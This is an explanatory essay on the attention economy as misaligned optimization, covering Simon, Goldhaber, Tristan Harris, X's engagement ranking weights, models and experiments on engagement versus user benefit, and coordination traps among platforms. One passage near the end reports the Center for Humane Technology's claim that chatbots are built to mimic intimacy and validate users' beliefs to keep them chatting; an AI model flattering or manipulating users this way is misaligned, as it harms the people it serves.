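# The attention economy as an example of misaligned optimization

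## Attention as the scarce resource, from Herbert Simon to Tristan Harris

The attention economy is a market in which others compete for people's scarce attention. Information is easy to copy, and there is far more of it than anyone can take in, so a newspaper, a video site or an advertiser needs some of a person's time before anything it publishes can have an effect. The economists George Loewenstein and Zachary Wojtowicz, in a 2025 review quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, put the average person's time on the internet at about six and a half hours a day.

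People who worry about AI cite the attention economy because it looks like an existing, large-scale case of a powerful optimizer pursuing a measure that differs from what people want. A few terms recur in that argument. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want, as when a video site counts minutes watched because it cannot count satisfaction. Misalignment is a gap between what a system in effect optimizes and what some party wants. The term is useful only if one names the party, because a feed can suit its owner and advertisers while serving its users badly.

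### Simon's rabbits

The idea that attention is scarce is much older than the software that competes for it. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, set it out in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which Conversable Economist quotes at length. His neighbours had bought their daughter two rabbits, which turned out to be a male and a female, and the neighbourhood was soon rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. When one thing multiplies, whatever it consumes runs short, and somebody has to decide how to share out what is left. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so, as Simon famously wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

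Simon also argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He told friends to calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. If a paper costs a dollar and takes an hour to read, and the reader values that hour at twenty dollars, the total cost is twenty-one dollars. The publisher receives only one of those dollars, so it has little reason of its own to be brief.

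Simon drew a rule for designers from this: a new machine or department relieves the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces his example of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without considering whether the foreign minister could read any faster. By Simon's test, the printers made things worse. He thought a manager's information system should reduce the time the manager had to spend receiving information.

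The two other speakers on Simon's panel had doubts. Karl Deutsch thought Simon's account was too lean. He said that paying attention includes recognizing a thing, tracking it, interpreting it, responding and learning from the result, and that much of this depends on memory. He wanted some redundancy, so that the one item that mattered would not be lost at a single bottleneck. Martin Shubik's remark is more relevant to current worries about the attention economy. He said one can easily swindle small shareholders by sending them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. A supplier who knows the limits of a reader's attention can use them against the reader. Simon's defence in such encounters was his father's rule never to sign in the presence of a salesman, which gives the customer time to go home, think it over and find the hole in the argument the next day.

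### Whether attention would replace money

Simon was writing about organizations, but Michael Goldhaber applied the idea to everyone. His 1997 essay in *Wired* helped popularize the phrase "attention economy", according to a *New York Times* profile excerpted in beSpacific's *The internet rewired our brains. He predicted it would*. Goldhaber made the argument at greater length in *The Attention Economy*, a text he drafted for a conference on digital information in January 1997. He argued that economies are based on what is scarce, and that there can't be an information economy because information on the internet is overflowing. In his account, attention moves through the network in the opposite direction from information, from the reader of a page back to its writer.

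Goldhaber argued that the supply of attention is fixed and the demand for it is unlimited. A person can attend fully to roughly one other person at a time. Devices can't increase the supply, Goldhaber (1996) reasoned in an earlier draft of *The Attention Economy and the Net*, because anything capable of real attention would want at least as much in return. On the demand side, nobody can ride in more than one car at once, but a film director can enjoy the attention of a billion people. Most of us get much less and make do with what he called illusory attention, the feeling that a face on a screen is speaking to us in particular.

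His boldest claim was that money "has no essential function" in a pure attention economy, because fans will do so much for a star that someone with enough attention can get anything without paying. He expected money to fade as noble titles had, keeping its glamour long after it stopped mattering. In the *Wired* essay, which RealKM's *Attention Shoppers* quotes, he wrote that the flow of attention would eventually replace the flow of money altogether.

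The online journal *First Monday* published Goldhaber's paper and, in its next issue, a reply by its managing editor. In that reply, *Economics is dead. Long live economics!*, Ghosh (1997) accepted that attention was the scarce resource but denied that this changed the economics. He argued that to an economist, scarce only means finite, and that supply and demand can operate without money. If people barter rice for cloth or fish and a crop fails, the terms of the barter shift. Goldhaber had said that performers cannot hold an audience by repeating themselves, but Ghosh saw this as ordinary diminishing marginal utility (the tenth viewing of a *Die Hard* film gives less pleasure than the ninth). He added that attention already had a price, because the advertising industry is based on buying and selling it.

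Ghosh had the stronger argument. *Attention Currencies*, a later paper that looks back on the debate, reports that opinion moved towards seeing attention as the next stage in companies' fight for consumers' money. The data on media revenue in MIT Technology Review's *How Money Follows Attention—Eventually* show money going where attention goes, with no sign that money is withering away. Goldhaber was right, though, that money cannot reliably buy attention directly. Nobody could pay a roomful of people enough to listen closely to a reading of the phone book. An advertiser therefore has to go to someone who already has an audience and can charge for access to it. Goldhaber thought stars, free of corporate packaging, would fill this role, but much of it went instead to search and social media companies, which Loewenstein and Wojtowicz count among today's most profitable businesses.

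### Advice to managers

In 2001 Thomas Davenport and John Beck, two consultants at Accenture, brought the idea to business readers with their book *The Attention Economy*. Accenture's press release, *Information Glut has Caused "Corporate Attention Deficit Disorder"* (2001), gives their definition of attention as focused mental engagement on a particular item of information. Awareness comes first and becomes attention only when the information means enough to a person to prompt possible action. For example, someone who hears their phone buzz has only awareness until they read the message and wonder how to answer it.

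By this standard, the engagement that platforms record is a weak measure of attention and an even weaker measure of benefit to users. A phone can log ninety minutes of scrolling during which the user focused on almost nothing.

Davenport and Beck wanted to help companies, and in an article for Ivey Business Journal they said every business must work out how to get and hold other people's attention and how to allocate its own. Their example of the first problem was the grocery trade, where a store stocks about 40,000 different items and the average household buys 150 of them in a year. Their example of the second was an energy joint venture that had 158 improvement initiatives under way at once and poor results despite high oil prices, until a new chief executive cut the list to three or four. These are consultants' anecdotes, with no comparison group. Davenport and Beck treat customers' attention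 purely as something to win, and do not consider whether customers gain by giving it.

### Harris at Google and in the Senate

Tristan Harris raised that question from inside Google, one of the winners in the competition for attention. He had been a magician as a child, had studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, and came to Google when it bought his company in 2011. Harris (2017) recalled in *Questioning What You Do* that the designers on the Gmail team, which he joined, talked about making email fun and engaging, but never about when it made a real difference to anyone's life. In 2013 he wrote up his concerns in a slide deck, half expecting to lose his job over it, and sent it to about ten people. By the next day, 450 people had it open at the same time, and it reached Larry Page, then the chief executive. An executive offered Harris a place to study ethical design, and he chose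 the title "design ethicist".

The psychologist Paul Marsden has published a transcript of the deck as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*. Harris listed five human weaknesses that products exploit:

- People misjudge how long things take. A notification about a tagged photo is really an invitation to spend twenty minutes on Facebook.
- Unpredictable rewards are the hardest to give up, which is how slot machines make their money.
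- Fear of missing something important keeps people checking.
- People choose worse when they react than when they pause.
- Stress makes them likelier to give in to an urge.

Harris described an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which a company that stopped exploiting these weaknesses would lose ground to those that continued. This claim about competition needs its own test. In 2013 he looked to Google for a remedy. It was big enough to set standards for everyone, and he thought it had "fortunate incentives" because a search engine answers a question and lets people get on with their lives.

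Harris soon lost that faith. According to a biography published by Deutsche Telekom, he left Google in 2016 to work on Time Well Spent, a non-profit initiative to reform the attention economy. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a design goal for Facebook, and later that year Apple and Google announced phone features with the same aim. Harris also founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018 with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, the designer whom Utopias' *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* credits with inventing infinite scroll.

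Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed, because companies lacked the right incentives. His leading example was YouTube, which Google owns.

In his testimony, Harris describes a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". Advertisers pay for attention, which is limited, so companies compete for it by appealing to increasingly basic impulses. The race begins with pull to refresh, where the user drags the screen down and may find something new, like a gambler pulling the lever of a slot machine. Infinite scroll then removes the end of the page, where a reader would have stopped. Follower counts and likes then bring users back for other people's approval, and users work to build audiences of their own, which keeps everybody else there too. In the last stage, companies compete on prediction. Harris says YouTube uses past clicks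 and views to build a model of each viewer, which he called a voodoo doll, tries millions of videos on the model, and plays the one most likely to keep that viewer watching.

This is credible as an account of what designers were trying to do, since Harris had seen their work firsthand. His figure that recommendations drove 70% of YouTube's traffic came from the company's own chief product officer. His claims about effects on people are much weaker. He asserted that social feedback fuelled a mental health crisis among teenagers, that beautifying photo filters fuelled body dysmorphic disorder, that maximizing watch time tilts viewers towards "crazytown", and that the race for attention shortens attention spans and polarizes politics. He cited no experiment for any of these claims, such as one that switches a feature off for a random half of users and compares them with the rest.

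Harris's testimony relied on trends, surveys and counts. He said high depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170% between 2010 and 2017, but a great deal else changed in those years. He also said YouTube had recommended Alex Jones's InfoWars videos 15 billion times, which doesn't show how many people clicked or what they would have watched otherwise. In a study he cited by the investigative group Bellingcat, more than half of the fascist activists credited the internet with their conversion, but the sample did not include people who saw the same videos and were not converted. Some or all of the causal claims may be true, but the testimony is poor evidence for them.

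In 1971, Herbert Simon wrote that a system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A video recommender meets this condition, since it goes through millions of videos and puts forward one. But the condition is necessary rather than sufficient, and Simon took for granted that the filter served the person reading. The manager in his example gets a short summary and goes home. Tristan Harris's viewer gets an excellent choice of next video, and then another, because the company that runs the recommender sells the viewer's time to advertisers and earns more when the session runs longer. Harris argued that telling people to have more self-control ignores the thousand engineers on the other side of the screen, whose work reaches people wherever they take their phones.

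### The Center in 2026

The Center for Humane Technology has since shifted most of its focus to AI. Its guide for young people, Center for Humane Technology's *The Attention Economy*, still explains how social media companies sell attention to advertisers, but the menu on Center for Humane Technology's *Youth Toolkit* now lists the toolkit containing the guide under "Legacy Resources". The mission statement in Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* covers both technologies and blames "misaligned incentives" for the harm done by each. On that page, the Center still says without qualification that addictive design continues to drive polarization, loneliness and mental health crises. Center for Humane Technology's *Social Media in Society* reports considerable political action, counting 42 lawsuits by state attorneys general against Meta and laws to make social media safer for children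 in 47 US states.

In April 2026 the Center for Humane Technology released *The AI Roadmap*, a report with seven principles for building and governing AI. The third applies the old argument about attention to chatbots. According to the Center, companies have found that emotionally dependent users keep chatting, so they build products that mimic intimacy and validate users' beliefs. Goldhaber would have recognized this as illusory attention, now tailored to each user. But a chatbot company can profit from holding a user's attention without selling it to anyone because, in the Center's account, longer conversations provide more data, which makes the product more powerful.

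## How ranking by engagement departs from what users value

Tristan Harris told the Senate that YouTube predicts what each viewer will watch and plays whatever is most likely to keep them there. X, formerly Twitter, uses a similar method for its For You feed and publishes the code with a description of each step (X, 2026).

### From candidate posts to a feed

The recommender system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, it converts the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. It then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

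Next, a machine learning model estimates the probability that this user will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author and so on. The list of actions also includes unfriendly ones, such as muting the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

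X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and minus 234 for a report. These weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of what other users have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, although many people concluded that it does. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. After adding up the weighted probabilities, the system makes adjustments, such as multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

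The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that platforms change these weights often. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, a reply counted the same as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to the figures in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*.

Here is an invented example of what the weights can do. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, which is the same ratio as X's current one. The system has two posts to rank for one user:

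| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful explainer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Insult to the user's political opponents | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56 |

The insult ranks first, although the user would rate it lower if asked. With these probabilities, this happens whenever a reply counts for more than a like.

The negative weights help demote posts that users dislike enough to act against. With X's actual weights, the insult would score 0.28 and the other post 0.10, but a predicted 1 in 1,000 chance that the user will report the insult would subtract 0.23 and put it last. However, someone who enjoys an insult, or enjoys arguing with it, is unlikely to report it, so the negative weights miss posts that users join in with and later wish they hadn't seen.

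### Revealed and stated preferences

Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want. These can differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Of the 38 people who passed the other screening questions, only four showed no such gap. But the 38 were paid survey-takers reacting to a mock feed, so the proportion may not be the same in ordinary use.

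Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how the gap between what users engage with and what they value can mislead a platform. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

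In the model, each user has an impulsive self, called system 1, and a considered self, called system 2. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. While it wants more, each item is worth *v* on average, and the user gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. But each item also has a probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without stopping to think. Once the considered self has had enough, the user gains nothing from further items and still gives up *W* for each one, until an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

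If the user opens the app at all, the averages for a visit are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness raises the number of items viewed and lowers the benefit. To put numbers on this, let *W* be 1, *v* be 1.5 and *q* be 0.9, so that the considered self wants ten items on average:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
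|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| any higher | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

As a platform tries more and more moreish content, sessions grow from 10 items to 15, and then the user suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this set-up the content that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. The platform can't foresee the problem from session lengths alone. If it had instead improved its content so that the considered self wanted 14 items, with no moreishness, it would record the same 14 items as in the third row of the table, but the user's benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

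Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy, without the company incentives that Harris blamed. It still serves them badly because it can measure engagement but not benefit. A charity that judged its video site by watch time could make the same mistake.

The model doesn't imply that tempting content is always bad. If more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that the considered self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who laughs at videos for an hour and later says they should have been reading may be undervaluing the time they spent watching.

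Users could in principle train the ranker by refusing to engage with things that tempt them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Each time they skip the singer, they give up some enjoyment now in the hope of better recommendations later. If enough other listeners prefer the singer, skipping is worthwhile only for people who consider more than *b*/(*b* − *a*) future recommendations, where *b* is the value of calm music to the listener and *a* is the value of the singer. That means more than five recommendations if the values are 10 and 8, and more than ten if they are 10 and 9, so users must look further ahead when the temptation is nearly as good as what they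 want. People who don't look that far ahead give in, and the system keeps recommending the singer.

Shirali found that a button for signalling disinterest reduces this burden even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. In the case with values of 10 and 8, if the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long and the nuisance of a click is set at 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. His results assume that users know what each item is worth to them, which is an optimistic assumption. Few people use the controls that platforms already offer. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that around 1% or 2% do. He said people make more use of the small X on Facebook and Instagram, which removes a post with one tap.

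### Experiments on real feeds

These models show that engagement can mislead a platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined whether this happened on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten in the feed that Twitter ranked by engagement, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all the posts in shuffled order.

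The engagement-ranked posts expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread among the chronological posts. They also expressed more animosity towards political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Reading the engagement-ranked posts made users feel somewhat worse about their political opponents.

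Milli and colleagues also asked whether users wanted to see posts like these. Overall, users slightly preferred the posts Twitter's ranking chose, by 0.06 SD, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. That extra time seems to have brought users little they valued and, on politics, posts they would rather not have seen. Still, the slight overall preference for the ranked posts counts against the view that engagement ranking makes feeds worse across the board.

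One remedy is to rank by stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues tested this by taking about twenty posts per user and keeping the ten that the user rated highest. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore create echo chambers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without animosity, hostile content fell a lot and users didn't see more from their own side, so this drawback may be fixable. Twitter had picked about half of the available posts for engagement, and a platform could draw on far more posts.

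The study is a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also probably understates the long-run effect of ranking, because people learn to write posts that rank well, and those posts appear in the chronological feed too.

Later work on X suggests that replies were a large part of the problem. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' answers to a standard questionnaire about their values, taken in autumn 2024, with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, while posts that X's ranking was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study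 Finds* (2026). But people often replied to posts that went against their values, and X's ranking seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed with this diagnosis. He told critics that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), that X knew this, and that a 15-fold boost to predicted replies on friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller boost, in which X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, making the weight four times as large. Bier was assessing his own fix, but if his estimate of the reduction is even roughly right, changing one weight removed most of the ragebait.

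Outside researchers can't control how X or Facebook ranks posts, so William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders do so. Their study, published in *Nature* and summarized in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive exchange.

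Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently from other users. After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

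This is good evidence that ranking by engagement is enough to produce an angrier feed, since the researchers knew exactly what each feed did. But it comes from two months on a left-leaning network, using an imitation of the big platforms' rankers. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such feeds change political opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a conservative shift on X, while earlier work on Meta's platforms found no effect.

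George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues found that hiding toxic content made people use social media less, the opposite of what might be expected if people would rather see less of it. In the experiment, which one of them describes in ProMarket, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension in the summer of 2022. For a random part of the group, it hid posts and comments that at least two people in ten would probably call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Over six weeks, the users with cleaner feeds spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook, and a combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. These users made up some of the lost time on other sites such as Reddit.

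To find out whether these users were worse off, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much participants would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People clicked on some of the toxic posts and then wanted more pay to read others like them. Other toxic posts didn't raise the pay people wanted, so toxicity isn't a reliable sign of harm to the reader either.

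Users whose extension hid toxic posts also wrote less toxic posts, whereas Brady's feeds did not change what people posted. The extension may have been a stronger treatment, since it hid comments as well as posts and worked on three sites.

### The case for engagement, and what platforms have added to it

Defenders of engagement ranking can say that it keeps people coming back, and Stray, who is critical of optimizing for engagement alone, accepts this. He told Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people do spend more time on things that matter to them.

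Kleinberg's model supports part of this argument. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. But a return visit shows only that the benefit is above zero. The user in the table keeps coming back as the benefit falls from 5 to 1, and leaves only when it reaches zero. A platform that relies on retention figures will therefore miss this decline, and learn that it has gone too far only when the user leaves.

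Platforms have known for years that engagement isn't enough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop in which 18 people, mostly from seven large platforms and several universities, tried to agree on what the industry had learned about alternatives. According to the paper, posts that get more engagement are in many cases of lower quality, with clickbait as the plainest example, yet giving more weight to quality tends to improve long-term retention.

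The best evidence for this comes from Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. In a 2019 experiment, Facebook removed all its quality signals, such as predictions of clickbait, from some users' feeds, and those users ended up using Facebook less. This seems to conflict with the toxic-content experiment, in which people used Facebook less when their feeds had less toxic content. The experiments removed different things, but timing may explain much of the difference in results. According to Iyer, quality signals reduced engagement at first and their benefits took two years to appear, while the toxic-content experiment's browser extension ran for only six weeks.

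A click doesn't show how a person felt after reading an article, so platforms also survey a small number of users about particular posts. YouTube has asked whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was good for the world. The platforms then use the same technique that predicts clicks to train a model to predict how each user would answer about posts they weren't asked about. They add this prediction to the sum used to rank posts.

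How a platform asks users what they want can also matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. When participants used a structured manual process to specify their feeds instead, their preferences split almost evenly.

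Another signal is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. Stray argued that an article liked by both Republicans and Democrats is probably better than one liked by only one side. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, already work on this principle. Such a signal might also offset the echo-chamber problem that Milli and colleagues found. Facebook went further for political posts and removed some of the engagement terms from the formula, probably those for comments and reshares. Two other platforms told the workshop that they had done the same, though Stray could not name them.

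No large platform still ranks by engagement alone, and Stray thinks none has since about 2015. Iyer agreed that companies had added quality signals but said that engagement remained the dominant part of the formula. He thought the two-year wait was a large part of the reason, since it's hard to persuade a manager to accept worse figures now for an uncertain benefit later. Another reason may be that a platform acting alone risks losing some of its users' time to rivals, as when users went to Reddit after their Facebook feeds became cleaner.

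## Competition for attention and the Moloch argument

A platform that wants to improve its feed may fear losing users to rivals if it does. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this kind of trap in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever has gone wrong with civilization. Alexander uses it for competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves no one better off.

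One of his examples is an island of rats who have plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to forage, and more of their young survive. Eventually no rat makes art, and they are all as hungry as before, because their rivals now forage just as hard. None of them wanted this, but any rat that went back to art would starve.

Alexander also had to explain why the world isn't already much worse. He pointed to spare resources, physical limits, and laws and other ways of coordinating. He also argued that competition often rewards those who serve people well. Coffee growers, for example, compete by selling coffee that customers like. But if a pesticide raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, growers who refuse to use it will lose out to those who use it. On this account, competition improves the qualities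 buyers can judge while sacrificing others that they can't.

### From headlines to feeds

Five months later, Alexander applied the argument to the media in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). He began with the animal rights group PETA, which had infuriated people by offering to pay poor Detroit families' water bills if they stopped eating meat. Vegan Outreach, a more careful charity with the same cause, angers nobody, and hardly anyone has heard of it.

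Alexander thought news coverage worked the same way. Among white Americans with an opinion, 63% sided with Eric Garner, a black man who died after a New York police officer choked him, while 73% sided with the officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson. Garner's death came first and was the better case for a campaign against police brutality, but Brown's dominated the news for months. Alexander thought this happened because people talk about what divides them. An editor who wants to raise awareness can run the clear-cut story, but readers and advertising money will go to the divisive one.

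His evidence was thin. He picked the cases himself, and his only readership figures came from his own blog, where posts about charity drew about 2,000 views and the most divisive posts about 16,000. Those posts also differed in ways other than divisiveness.

The essay also mixes two mechanisms, and only one of them needs competing publishers. On Tumblr, a blogging site, users at the time could answer a post only by reposting it to their own followers, so anyone who insulted a post also showed it to a new audience. That would spread anger even if Tumblr were the only site on the internet. The other mechanism is the media's pursuit of viewers and advertising. A reprint in the *New Statesman*, Alexander (2015), *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*, leaves out Moloch and loses little, since "discoordinated flailing responses to incentives" expresses the same idea.

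Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, brought the Moloch argument to a wider audience. In a 2023 TED talk, she gave the example of beauty filters, which even people who dislike them feel they have to use because ordinary faces look worse beside retouched ones. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about catastrophic risk, argued more broadly on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in 2021 that many of the problems the podcast had covered, including addiction and polarization, were symptoms of a general failure to coordinate. Boeree's example and Schmachtenberger's claim illustrate the argument but don't test it.

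### A game with two platforms

An invented game shows how the trap would work. Two platforms, A and B, live off advertising. Each can hold back or use compulsive design, such as videos that play one after another without end. Each cell gives A's earnings first and then B's:

| | B holds back | B uses compulsive design |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A uses compulsive design | 70, 30 | 45, 45 |

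If B avoids compulsive design, A earns 70 by using it and 50 by avoiding it. If B uses it, A earns 45 by using it too and 30 by avoiding it. A therefore earns more with compulsive design whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both use it and earn 45 each, although they would earn 50 each if both avoided it.

This result requires that attention be limited, so that one platform's gain comes out of the other's share, and that the platforms have no way to bind each other. The total falls from 100 to 90 when both use compulsive design because, say, it costs money and drives some users away. If a law imposed a fine of more than 20 for compulsive design, each platform would do better to avoid it regardless of what the other did, and both would earn 50.

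The platforms might both give up compulsive design without a law if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each avoids it until the other uses it, then uses it permanently. The first to use it gains 20 this year and loses 5 in every later year, so the move isn't profitable for a company that values next year's money at 80% or more of this year's. Most large companies are that patient. But each would have to notice when the other started using compulsive design, which is hard when most platforms keep their ranking weights private.

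### Whether a monopolist would do the same

A company that owned every platform and sold advertising by the minute would still want users to spend more time on them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a single platform with no competitors drives its users' benefit down to zero by maximizing engagement. The harm may therefore come mostly from the business model rather than from competition, which Harris blamed for a "race to the bottom".

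Whether the platforms are in a trap depends on where the extra minutes come from. In the table above they come from the rival, so a company that owned both A and B would avoid compulsive design and earn 100 instead of 90. Suppose instead that compulsive design mostly takes time from sleep and friends, and that each platform earns 60 when both use it. An owner of both would then choose compulsive design too and earn 120. The platforms would not be in a trap, because both would earn more, and only their users would lose.

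Real platforms probably take minutes from both sources, since the users whose feeds became less toxic spent less time on the platform but moved only some of that time to other sites. Competition makes it harder for a platform to improve alone, because a small company that gave up revenue for its users' sake might not survive. A monopolist could survive the loss, but it would make that choice only if its managers cared about users, and nothing forces them to.

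Competition can also help users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a better rival raises *W*, the value of the user's alternatives. If *W* rises from 1 to 1.2 in the earlier example, the longest session the user will accept falls from 15 items to 12.5, and the platform has to cut back on content that appeals only to impulse. This works only if users can tell that the rival is better for them, just as competition among the coffee growers protects customers only if they know about the pesticide.

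Competition can explain why a platform finds it hard to reform alone, but a platform that sells attention by the minute would have little reason to reform even if it had no competitors.

### A trap among users

People can also trap each other on a platform, whether or not it has rivals. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers told them they would get a randomly chosen offer only if their answers implied they would accept it, so anyone who exaggerated their price risked missing an offer they would have liked.

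On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then described a plan for all participating students at the university to leave together if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. When the researchers were asking everyone else to leave too, users wanted $39 to leave TikTok and $37 to leave Instagram. When the choice was whether everyone, themselves included, should leave, the average user would pay $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram.

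The sign changes because the questions compare the platform with different alternatives. Let *E* be what TikTok's existence is worth to a user, and *N* what it is worth to be off TikTok while everyone else is on it, both measured against a campus without TikTok. Then

price of leaving alone = *E* − *N*

For the average user, *E* is −24 and the price of leaving alone is 55, so *N* is −79. TikTok's existence costs this user $24 over four weeks, but being the only one off it would cost $79, so the user stays. A researcher who measured only the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

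These are averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, so many others were content with things as they were. A later policy brief by the same researchers, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would also pay to be rid of it for four weeks. Among users who wished a platform gone, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers found no such trap for map apps, which only 5% of students would rather live without.

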